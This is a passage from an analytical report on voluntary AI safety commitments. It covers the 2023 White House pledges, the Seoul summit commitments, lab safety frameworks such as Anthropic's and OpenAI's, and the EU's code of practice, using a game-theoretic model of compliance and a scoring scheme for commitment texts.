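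2. A rule that everyone has to agree pulls a text towards the most reluctant signatory. Texts that only willing labs sign should be stricter than texts that try to include the whole industry. If a reluctant lab signs something much stricter than it had accepted before, it may be under some separate pressure, or it may not intend to comply.

3. Clauses that serve the labs appear first, and labs keep them best. Sharing information about hackers, for example, helps a lab protect its own models, so it needs no threat to agree to this. A lab will be much more tempted to drop a promise to hold back a profitable model. Keeping a promise of this kind at great expense, without any threat in sight, would be evidence against the model.

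4. Compliance falls when the threat recedes. In the model, the kept level drops by 1.2 points for every 10 percentage points taken off p′. Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, make a similar point about farmers who pollute rivers and lakes. If the farmers can undo their measures and no longer expect a tax, they have no incentive to continue, even if they met the target the year before. In their model, the regulator therefore keeps the threat in place permanently. Labs should cut back their expensive safeguards first, and these may weaken quietly before any lab formally withdraws.

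5. Labs that fear rivals ask for binding law. Part of the cost of a safeguard is the customers who leave for a competitor that doesn't have it. Suppose that half of the 6 points a lab gives up in an agreement are lost customers. A law at the same level would bind the competitors too, so the lab would keep its customers. Even if the law made the remaining work 20 per cent more expensive, it would cost the lab only 3.6 points. Lyon and Maxwell note that companies don't always want to prevent regulation, and that some environmental strategies aim to raise rivals' costs. A lab's support for a law may therefore be a sign that it fears unsafe competition, or that it expects smaller competitors to struggle with the rules. Either motive fits the prediction.

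Testing the first prediction requires an estimate of p that doesn't come from the agreement's text. Otherwise a strong text could count as evidence of a serious threat, and the prediction could never fail. Better evidence would be whether a bill was before the legislature, whether it had the votes, and whether officials already had legal powers they could use.

### Measuring the strength of a text

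The strength score rates the wording of a commitment text from 0 to 10 by adding up its scores on five questions. On each question, a text gets 0 if it doesn't address the point, 1 if the wording is hedged or leaves the decision to the lab, and 2 if the wording is specific and the decision is outside the lab's control.

| Question | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Is the duty specific and dated? | A general duty, or one without a deadline | Named measures with a date |
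| Is there a limit at which a lab must stop, and who sets it? | The lab sets its own limit | Someone else sets the limit, or the text fixes it |
| Does someone the lab did not choose check? | Outside checks "where appropriate", or by a checker the lab picks | A checker with a right to look, whom the lab did not choose |
| Must the lab disclose results? | The lab decides what to disclose | The text says what the lab must disclose and to whom |
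| Does breach or exit cost anything? | A vague or discretionary consequence | A stated penalty that someone else imposes |

Suppose a text says only that labs will test their most capable models and will not release any whose risks they consider unacceptable. It gets 1 point for the general duty to test and 1 for a limit that the labs set themselves. Its total is 2 because it has no outside checks, disclosure or penalty. If the same text named the tests, gave a start date and let a government institute carry them out on every model, it would score 5. It would gain another point if the institute, instead of the lab, decided which models were too dangerous to release.

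The last question bears most directly on whether labs will comply, because a penalty for breach is part of the exit cost e. Disclosure and outside checks can also raise e, since a lab faces no penalty for a breach that nobody discovers.

The score is crude. It gives every question equal weight, although a strict limit with no one to check it may be worth very little, and two careful readers could disagree about whether a clause deserves 1 point or 2. It also uses a different scale from the safeguard level s, so a lab whose text scores 5 does not necessarily lose 5 points in the model. The score rates only what a lab has promised, so it doesn't fall if the lab ignores the text.

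## The White House commitments of 2023

The labs' first major safety promises to a government began with a meeting on 4 May 2023. Officials including Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (White House, 2023). According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, officials told the four companies to come back in a month with ideas for rules. Reed's office then worked with them on a document of what they might agree to. When critics called the result toothless, officials replied that it was what they could do in a month.

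The talks took ten weeks, according to Shivaram's *Biden and tech leaders announce commitments to manage artificial intelligence* (2023). On 21 July President Joe Biden announced that seven companies had signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced that Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI had also signed. Apple signed in July 2024.

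### What a lab would have faced without signing

Congress was not close to passing an AI law. A data privacy bill had failed in 2022, and according to the profile of Reed, this persuaded the White House that Congress was too slow to regulate technology. Senators were still learning about AI, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had planned at least nine forums with experts for September and October. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* described the forums as a step towards consensus on legislation. The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023) noted that the United States still had no comprehensive AI law by November.

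An executive order was much more likely, because the president can issue one without Congress. In June, Fortune (2023) reported that the White House was preparing federal actions on AI while seeking commitments from companies. On signing day, Biden repeated that he would take executive action in the coming weeks and said that managing the risks would need "some new laws, regulations, and oversight" (White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023)).

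The order came on 30 October. According to the official summary, discussed in thezvi's blog post *On the Executive Order*, it used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government. The Act lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The order didn't require licences, and Axios (2023) called the approach "more carrot than stick".

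The order applied to a lab whether or not it had signed, so the prospect of it gave labs little reason to accept stricter terms. A lab that refused to sign would have lost a place at the announcement, some goodwill among officials, perhaps some reputation, and a rare chance to act together with its rivals. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) quotes Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, calling the industry "supercompetitive" and saying the companies "wouldn't come together under other circumstances". All of these benefits are part of w, the signing benefit in the previous section's model, and none is large next to a lab's sales.

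### The eight promises

The White House's July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight commitments. The first is red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack new models in search of dangerous behaviour. Companies promised to give significant attention to five areas: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; hacking; models' use of tools and control of physical systems; models that copy themselves; and societal harms such as bias. The text does not require a company to change its plans if the testers find a problem.

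The second commitment covers sharing information on dangerous capabilities and on attempts to get around safeguards. The companies firmly committed to set up or join a forum, which "can" then help members share information, but they did not promise to share anything in particular.

The third commitment is to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Companies agreed to limit access to staff who need it, run a programme for detecting insider threats and store the weights securely. A lab has strong commercial reasons to do this anyway, and the text describes the weights as core intellectual property. The fourth commitment is to reward outsiders who report flaws, through prizes or bounties like those software companies already pay for security bugs.

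The fifth commitment covers watermarks and other ways of showing that a picture, video or recording came from an AI system, but it does not cover text. The sixth is the most precise of the eight. Companies promised to publish a report for each significant new public release, covering the model's safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and results in adversarial testing. A company may withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities if it judges that publishing them would be irresponsible.

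The seventh commitment is to research societal risks, and the eighth and last is to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer. The eighth is hardly a safeguard, since it commits companies to keep building useful products.

*AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* remarked at the time that companies might already be following most of the commitments. If so, the agreement recorded existing practice and did little to change it, as one would expect from a deal in which the labs gave up very little.

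The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), is a little looser. Companies would now test and share information "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", and would look into the five risk areas only "where relevant". A company writes many of its own contracts, so the reference to contractual obligations could excuse it from much of the testing and sharing.

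### Which models, and for how long

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier". They list GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excludes any system no more capable than GPT-4, and probably specialised systems too. Every model the signatories were selling in July 2023 was therefore exempt from the testing and reporting promises.

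The clause meant that signing imposed almost no immediate burden, since any burden would come only with the next generation of models. It also made agreement easier among unequal labs. A lab that expected to trail the leader could sign without expecting its models ever to come within scope, so even the most reluctant lab had little reason to object.

The text doesn't specify whether "current" means July 2023 or the moment of a model's release, and how much the clause exempts depends on which it is. If it means July 2023, the frontier is fixed at that date, and most leading models released since have been in scope. If it means the moment of release, only a model that beats every rival counts, and a lab could match the leader's abilities a month later without having to test its model or report on it.

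The September version compares each new model with the same company's previous best, which makes it stricter than the July version for companies far behind the leaders. Suppose the best model in the industry rates 9 on some scale and a company's own best rates 5. If the company's next model rates 7, the September wording covers it but the July wording does not. The change was probably necessary, because several of the eight newcomers were unlikely ever to lead the industry and would otherwise have promised very little about their models.

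In the other clause, companies "intend" the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This is attractive to labs because they wouldn't have to honor the promises on top of a law on the same subject, and if the law copied the promises, the labs would have written its first draft. Shivaram reported that some experts worried large companies were getting a head start in setting the agenda.

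The US government gave up nothing in return for the commitments. Germany's government had offered to hold back its energy tax, but the White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. When the threat of a law remains after signing, the most a lab will accept in the model falls from 12p + w to w. With p = 0.2 and w = 1, that is a drop from 3.4 to 1, and an even split of the gain gives a level of 0.5 instead of 2.7.

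Labs may still have hoped that signing would make a law less likely. That hope fits Fleckinger and Glachant's model of self-regulation, in which a regulator gains less from a law once companies have adopted some safeguards themselves. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in the following months, but its record on privacy legislation suggests that it might well have passed none even without the commitments.

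### Measuring compliance

The commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, told NPR (2023) that the administration would use "every lever" it had, but there was no exact plan for what to do if a company fell short.

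Two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, such as whether a company has an insider threat programme. This gave 480 scores. A company got a point only if the search found documents, published by the company itself by 31 December 2024, showing that it had done what the indicator required.

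The researchers collected company policies, technical reports and similar documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find more. Two of them independently scored all 480 items and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments, which do not define what counts as keeping them.

The average company scored 53 per cent, and none satisfied every indicator.

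| Signed | Score by company (per cent) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13 |

The six highest-scoring companies are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They average 74 per cent, against 41 for the other ten. Apple had only five months from signing to the cut-off date. The eight companies that signed in September 2023 had more than fifteen months, so Wang and colleagues doubt that time explains their lower scores. They suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to what the commitments required.

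The scores by commitment vary even more.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23 |

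The first figure is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got the points by default, though the other half still averaged 84 per cent. The last figure is uncertain because the paper gives it as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets no points for weight security in the prose and full marks in the table. Palantir's overall score is 37 per cent with no points for weight security and 47 per cent with full marks, and the higher score fits the reported average.

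### Which promises companies kept

Prediction 3 was that labs would do best at keeping the clauses that serve their own interests. The reporting commitment gives the cleanest comparison, because all seven of its indicators cover information that companies promised to publish. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which they would want to tell customers anyway, but only five published safety evaluations. Information sharing looks similar. All 16 had joined a forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models. They were also the only two that tested for all the risks listed in the red-teaming commitment.

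Two results fit the prediction less well. Labs have strong reason to guard their weights, yet weight security scored lowest. Secrecy may be the reason, since publishing details of their defences would help thieves. Bounties also scored low, but secrecy can't explain that, because people have to know about a reward to claim it. Either companies see little value in outside reports of AI flaws, or the prediction is wrong about the bounty clause.

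The harder part of prediction 3, that labs will be tempted to drop promises that cost them sales, can't be tested on this text because none of the eight commitments requires a company to delay or withhold a model.

### Broken promises or missing evidence

A zero in the study means that the researchers found no adequate public proof, so a company could have kept a promise and still scored zero. Only the sixth commitment included publishing evidence. Other zeros may reflect promises that hardly applied to the company, such as securing weights at a business that hardly develops models. The scope clause in the July wording could also explain some zeros, because Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, and the clause may not have required testing for a flagship that never passed the frontier.

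Some of the points are also generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for useful steps even where a company also did things that worked against the same goal. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

Better evidence of real shortfalls comes from what companies offered as proof of compliance. Meta counted public documents about its models as information sharing, though that commitment was meant to cover information the public doesn't see. Salesforce cited a bug bounty programme without specifying whether it covered its AI systems. A company that promised to publish something and didn't has broken its promise, so the eleven companies with no published safety evaluations are the strongest case, apart from any whose models were out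 of scope. Outsiders can't tell whether companies kept their commitments on weight security.

Earlier checks relied on asking the companies. On the first anniversary, *MIT Technology Review* wrote to the seven original signatories, and all but Inflection replied. The magazine found more red-teaming and watermarking but could not establish what the commitments themselves had changed, according to the Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence "patchy". In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, was still emailing Amazon's press office to ask about the company's progress.

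The law may even have discouraged companies from publishing detailed accounts of their compliance. In *Busy Week in AI* (2023), the law firm Proskauer found no enforcement mechanism in the commitments but thought that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could investigate a false claim of compliance. A company that published nothing would avoid that risk.

### After the change of administration

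Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on taking office in January 2025. Nobody cancelled the commitments, and the condition for their expiry had not clearly been met. In early March, Anthropic removed them from its website without an announcement, OODA Loop reported in *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the change. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honor its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

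Anthropic's transparency page, in the version dated July 2026, matches the company's safety practices to particular pledges, including the G7's international code of conduct, commitments made at a summit in Seoul and a later White House pledge on sexual images. It does not include the 2023 White House commitments. The same page describes a separate framework for complying with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. It is unclear whether a state law of this kind counts as regulation on "substantially the same issues", which would end the 2023 commitments, and their text doesn't specify who decides.

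Anthropic was among the best performers in the study and had published more than most about how it was meeting its commitments. Taking down that record led only to some unfriendly news stories, so the exit cost e was close to zero. This only loosely fits the prediction that compliance weakens when the threat recedes, because deleting a web page doesn't prove that the work behind it stopped. The compliance study's evidence ends three weeks before Trump took office, so it can't be used to check whether the work continued.

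### Strength score

The 2023 text scores 3 out of 10. Its duties get 1 point because they name some measures but set no deadlines. It gets no points for a limit because no test result obliges a company to stop. The promise of outside testing gets only 1 point because each company picks its own testers. Disclosure also gets 1. The required contents of the public reports are specific enough for 2, but each company decides which findings about dangerous capabilities are safe to publish, and those findings matter most. Breach and exit get no points because the text penalizes neither. A more lenient reading of disclosure would raise the total to 4.

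## The Seoul commitments and the labs' own safety frameworks

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen labs signed. Unlike the White House commitments of ten months earlier, the new ones could oblige a lab to hold back a model. The signatories were also a more international group than in Washington. Besides the large American labs and Canada's Cohere, they included Mistral AI of France, Zhipu of China, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

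A lab that refused to sign had little to fear from its hosts. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that when a journalist asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Labs had also faced few consequences for neglecting earlier promises. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, four labs agreed to open their models to testing before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

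### What the text requires

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments, which set one deadline. Each lab had to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. In a safety framework, a lab explains which dangers it tests for, how much risk it will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that level.

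The framework must set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be intolerable. The thresholds therefore apply to the risk that remains after safeguards, so a lab may release a model with dangerous abilities if it believes its safeguards work. The lab must also describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if risks exceed them. In the extreme, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep risks below the thresholds.

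Each lab sets its own thresholds and judges for itself how much risk remains. It should set the thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", explain its choice, and give examples of intolerable situations. The thresholds should also be consistent with any international agreement the home government has joined, which could in principle take the decision away from the lab. The UK government announced that 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds, but until they settle on some, the clause has nothing to refer to.

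Outside checks are also largely optional. Labs should consider results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate", and must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models. They promise to be open about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

The Seoul text has a broader scope than the White House text of July 2023. It covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a lab can't avoid the commitments by releasing a model that is only as good as its rival's. It also repeats the eight White House promises in one sentence as "current best practices", but weakens the one on information sharing to a promise to "work toward" it.

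Under the clause with the largest consequences, which comes near the beginning, a lab's approach "may evolve" if the lab publishes the change and its reasons. Labs liked this flexibility. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, praised "the commitments' emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science", according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024).

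### Who published a framework

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), three signatories already had safety frameworks when they signed the Seoul commitments: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and its comparisons are the most careful public record of what the labs wrote.

Several more frameworks came out around the opening of the Paris summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, and MLex (2025) noted that they included Chinese companies such as MiniMax.

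Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 version) found that twelve of them had published a framework. METR checked each framework for nine elements and recorded whether each was present, with the relevant passage. Three of the elements come directly from the Seoul commitments: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. The table combines these results with the names of the other eight signatories, which are listed in METR's tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

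| What the signatory had published | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A framework with all three elements | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 6 |
| A framework without at least one of them | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | 6 |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks from frontier models | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |

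Ten months after the deadline, fewer than a third of the signatories had a framework with all three promised elements. Cohere's had none of them. Amazon, Naver and xAI wrote conditions for halting deployment but not development, and Magic and Nvidia did the opposite. Inflection, which published no framework, had also scored lowest of the seven original signatories in the study of the White House commitments.

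METR's count is generous because it includes elements even if their wording is weak. METR credits xAI with thresholds, for example, though xAI's framework describes them as ones that the lab "may utilize". The count also covers only what labs wrote, and no case has publicly tested whether a lab would stop.

### How the promise to stop changed

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. The policy tied each level of model capability to a set of required safeguards. According to PC Gamer, it committed Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

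The promise stayed in the next three versions, but some of the rules around it became looser. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year and disclosed on its policy page some small lapses, including a round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. The new version extended the deadline to six months, because Anthropic thought the short interval led to rushed tests. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025 it decided that its security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders.

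In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the promise to pause regardless of what other labs do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in December 2026, separates the company's own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix on competitors keeps a duty to delay, but it applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a threshold for automating AI research, and it depends on what rivals are doing.

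| Situation of the rivals | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
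| One has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| At least one is close and has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The policy has no row for the last situation, which is also the most likely. Several labs are close to the frontier, and a single careless one is enough to release Anthropic from the duty in the second row. A lack of evidence has the same effect, since the duty begins only when Anthropic has "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor.

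These commitments may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expects from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it in July. But the appendix applies to particular models, and the filing doesn't name any, so it is unclear whether a duty to delay is any closer.

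Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they rely heavily on the argument that other labs' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must also approve. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must then publish the new text and list the changes.

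Some parts of the policy became stronger. Anthropic now promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and an outside review of any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Anthropic picks the reviewers, with the trust's approval.

OpenAI loosened its own commitment in April 2025, with the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The lab promises not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also be in place during development. The new version added a clause about competitors. OpenAI's announcement said that if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had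 really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

According to the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had not settled how it would respond to Critical models when the framework came out. The post concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had also dropped the requirement to test whether models could spread disinformation, making the test optional. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

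Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework sets its thresholds at capabilities that "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" if the lab takes no measures against them. The Seoul thresholds come later, at the point where a risk becomes intolerable. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's thresholds, the lab has reason to add safeguards, and it decides whether they are sufficient. METR found that the framework includes conditions for halting both development and deployment.

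Meta's promise is blunter. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk, it says "we will stop development". But Meta defines its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same harm, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable anything, so the definition can work like a competitor clause without mentioning competitors. Amazon's promise is much vaguer. Once a model crosses a critical threshold, the team developing it "will apply appropriate safeguards".

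### Competitor clauses in the model

A lab that has signed nothing can always match a careless rival. An unconditional promise to stop removes that option, or at least attaches an exit cost e to it. A competitor clause restores the option by letting the lab lower its safeguards to meet the competition without breaking its promise.

Suppose a lab has promised safeguards at level 6 and no law is expected. As in the example for prediction 5, the lab loses 3 points through the work itself and another 3 through customers who leave for rivals without the same safeguards. Breaking the promise would lose it 4 points. While its rivals have similar safeguards, the lab loses only 3 points by keeping the promise, so it does. If a rival drops its safeguards, keeping the promise would lose the lab 6 points, so it does better to break the promise and lose 4. A competitor clause would save it those 4 points.

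The clause also affects whether the lab signs. If there is an even chance that a rival will drop its safeguards, the promise lowers the lab's expected payoff by 3.5 points without the clause and 1.5 with it. If signing otherwise benefits the lab by 2 points, it will sign only with the clause. Governments may therefore get stricter wording, or more signatures, by allowing such clauses. But the promise can then lapse when another lab is being careless, which is when governments most need it.

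When the evidence about rivals is unclear, OpenAI's clause requires the lab to keep its safeguards, while Anthropic's appendix doesn't require it to delay. OpenAI's safeguards stay in force unless the lab establishes that a rival has behaved badly, and it has to announce any change. Anthropic has to delay only if it has established that it is well ahead or that its rivals are behaving well.

### The argument over stopping alone

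Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger depends on what all labs do together. If one lab paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful labs "would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this hasn't happened yet. It also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

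The conditional promise could also give rivals a reason to invest in safety and prove it, which an unconditional one can't. If every rival can show that its models are safe, Anthropic has to match them. Earlier versions of the policy had already warned that Anthropic might revise it if other labs did not make similar commitments. On this view, version 3.0 only made an existing condition explicit.

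Critics answer that labs were already racing in 2023, and that a promise to stop was valuable because it was supposed to hold in a race. Some regard version 3.0 as a broken promise and doubt that any lab's commitments are worth much if the most safety-minded lab can't keep its own. OpenAI's clause met similar objections, including from Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks to human survival. Critics can also point to the Seoul text, whose promise not to develop or deploy has no exception for the behaviour of rivals.

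A pause by a lab with a year's lead would gain a lot of time, but if rivals would have an equally capable model within weeks, a pause gains little and the lab may lose its influence. Anthropic's appendix reflects this reasoning, since it requires a delay when the company is clearly ahead. Because labs keep their best models secret, however, a lab will seldom have clear evidence that it is ahead and will always have some reason to think a rival is close.

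The defence is also weaker when several labs write such frameworks at once. If each lab may lower its safeguards when another does, then once one lab lowers them, all the others may too.

### Testing predictions 2 and 4

Prediction 2 was that a text everyone has to accept will suit the most reluctant signatory. This fits the common requirement in the Seoul text better than it fits the promise to stop. Sixteen labs from several continents accepted that promise, which the seven in Washington had not made, but each lab sets its own thresholds, so they didn't have to agree on how strict to be. A reluctant lab could sign the same sentence as Anthropic and then write a vaguer framework or none. The common requirement amounts to publishing something, and eight signatories did not do even that.

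The prediction also included a warning that a reluctant lab may sign strict terms without meaning to comply. MiniMax, which joined around the time of the deadline and published no framework, fits that description. But a small lab far behind the frontier might have thought the duty had little to do with it.

The toughest-firm principle also applies after signing, through the competitor clauses. Under Anthropic's appendix, one careless lab near the frontier is enough to cancel the duty to delay, so the least careful lab has the most influence on what a careful one must do.

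Prediction 4, that compliance falls when a law becomes less likely, has partial support. Anthropic gave up its unconditional pause thirteen months after Trump cancelled Biden's executive order, and named the lack of regulation as one reason. The smaller changes came first, which is consistent with the model. But some of them date from October 2024, when the order was still in force. Competition and the value of the sales that a pause would put at risk also rose during this period, and either could explain the change instead.

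The labs' promises on disclosure became stronger as the law moved toward requiring it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and to comply with it. The promise to stop, which SB 53 leaves to the developer, became weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal compliance in separate documents, so they can probably revise their voluntary policies without changing what California can enforce. Publishing a framework may even have made a stricter law less likely, as in Fleckinger and Glachant's model.

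One event fits the prediction badly. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026. Anthropic presented the pause as voluntary, nine months after it had removed its unconditional promise to pause. A lab can evidently stop without being obliged to, though it can also resume whenever it likes.

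### Strength score

The Seoul text scores 5 out of 10, two points more than the White House commitments. Its duties get 2 points because it describes the contents of the framework and sets a deadline. The promise not to develop or deploy models past a risk limit gets 1 because each lab chooses its own limit. Outside checks get 1 because they apply only "as appropriate", and disclosure gets 1 because labs may withhold what they consider commercially sensitive. Breach and exit get 0 because the text has no penalty for a lab that misses the deadline, and the six labs that published no framework remained on the list of signatories. A stricter reader might give the duties only 1 point, for a total of 4, because the deadline applies to writing the framework and not to any safeguard in it.

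## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to comply with the AI Act, a law that binds any company selling general-purpose AI models in the EU. A lab that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act, whereas a lab that refused to sign in Washington or Seoul could mostly go on setting its own safety rules.

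### The rules for labs that sign nothing

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. Every company that sells one in the EU must document it for the authorities and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

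The Act places further duties on the makers of models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that only the most advanced models make possible. They must assess and reduce that risk, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

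| Date | What changes for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin for new models, but the AI Office can't yet fine anyone |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains its powers to investigate and fine |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on sale before August 2025 must comply too |

高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to correct problems and impose fines. It can also make a company take a model off the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

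A fine of three per cent of a year's sales is about eleven days' revenue, so most labs would probably lose more by being shut out of the European market. Because the percentage applies to everything a company sells, Meta's maximum fine would depend mainly on its advertising business, even though the breach would concern its models.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed some of it. Rules for high-risk AI systems will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 where the system is part of a regulated product. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule.

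### What a signature is worth

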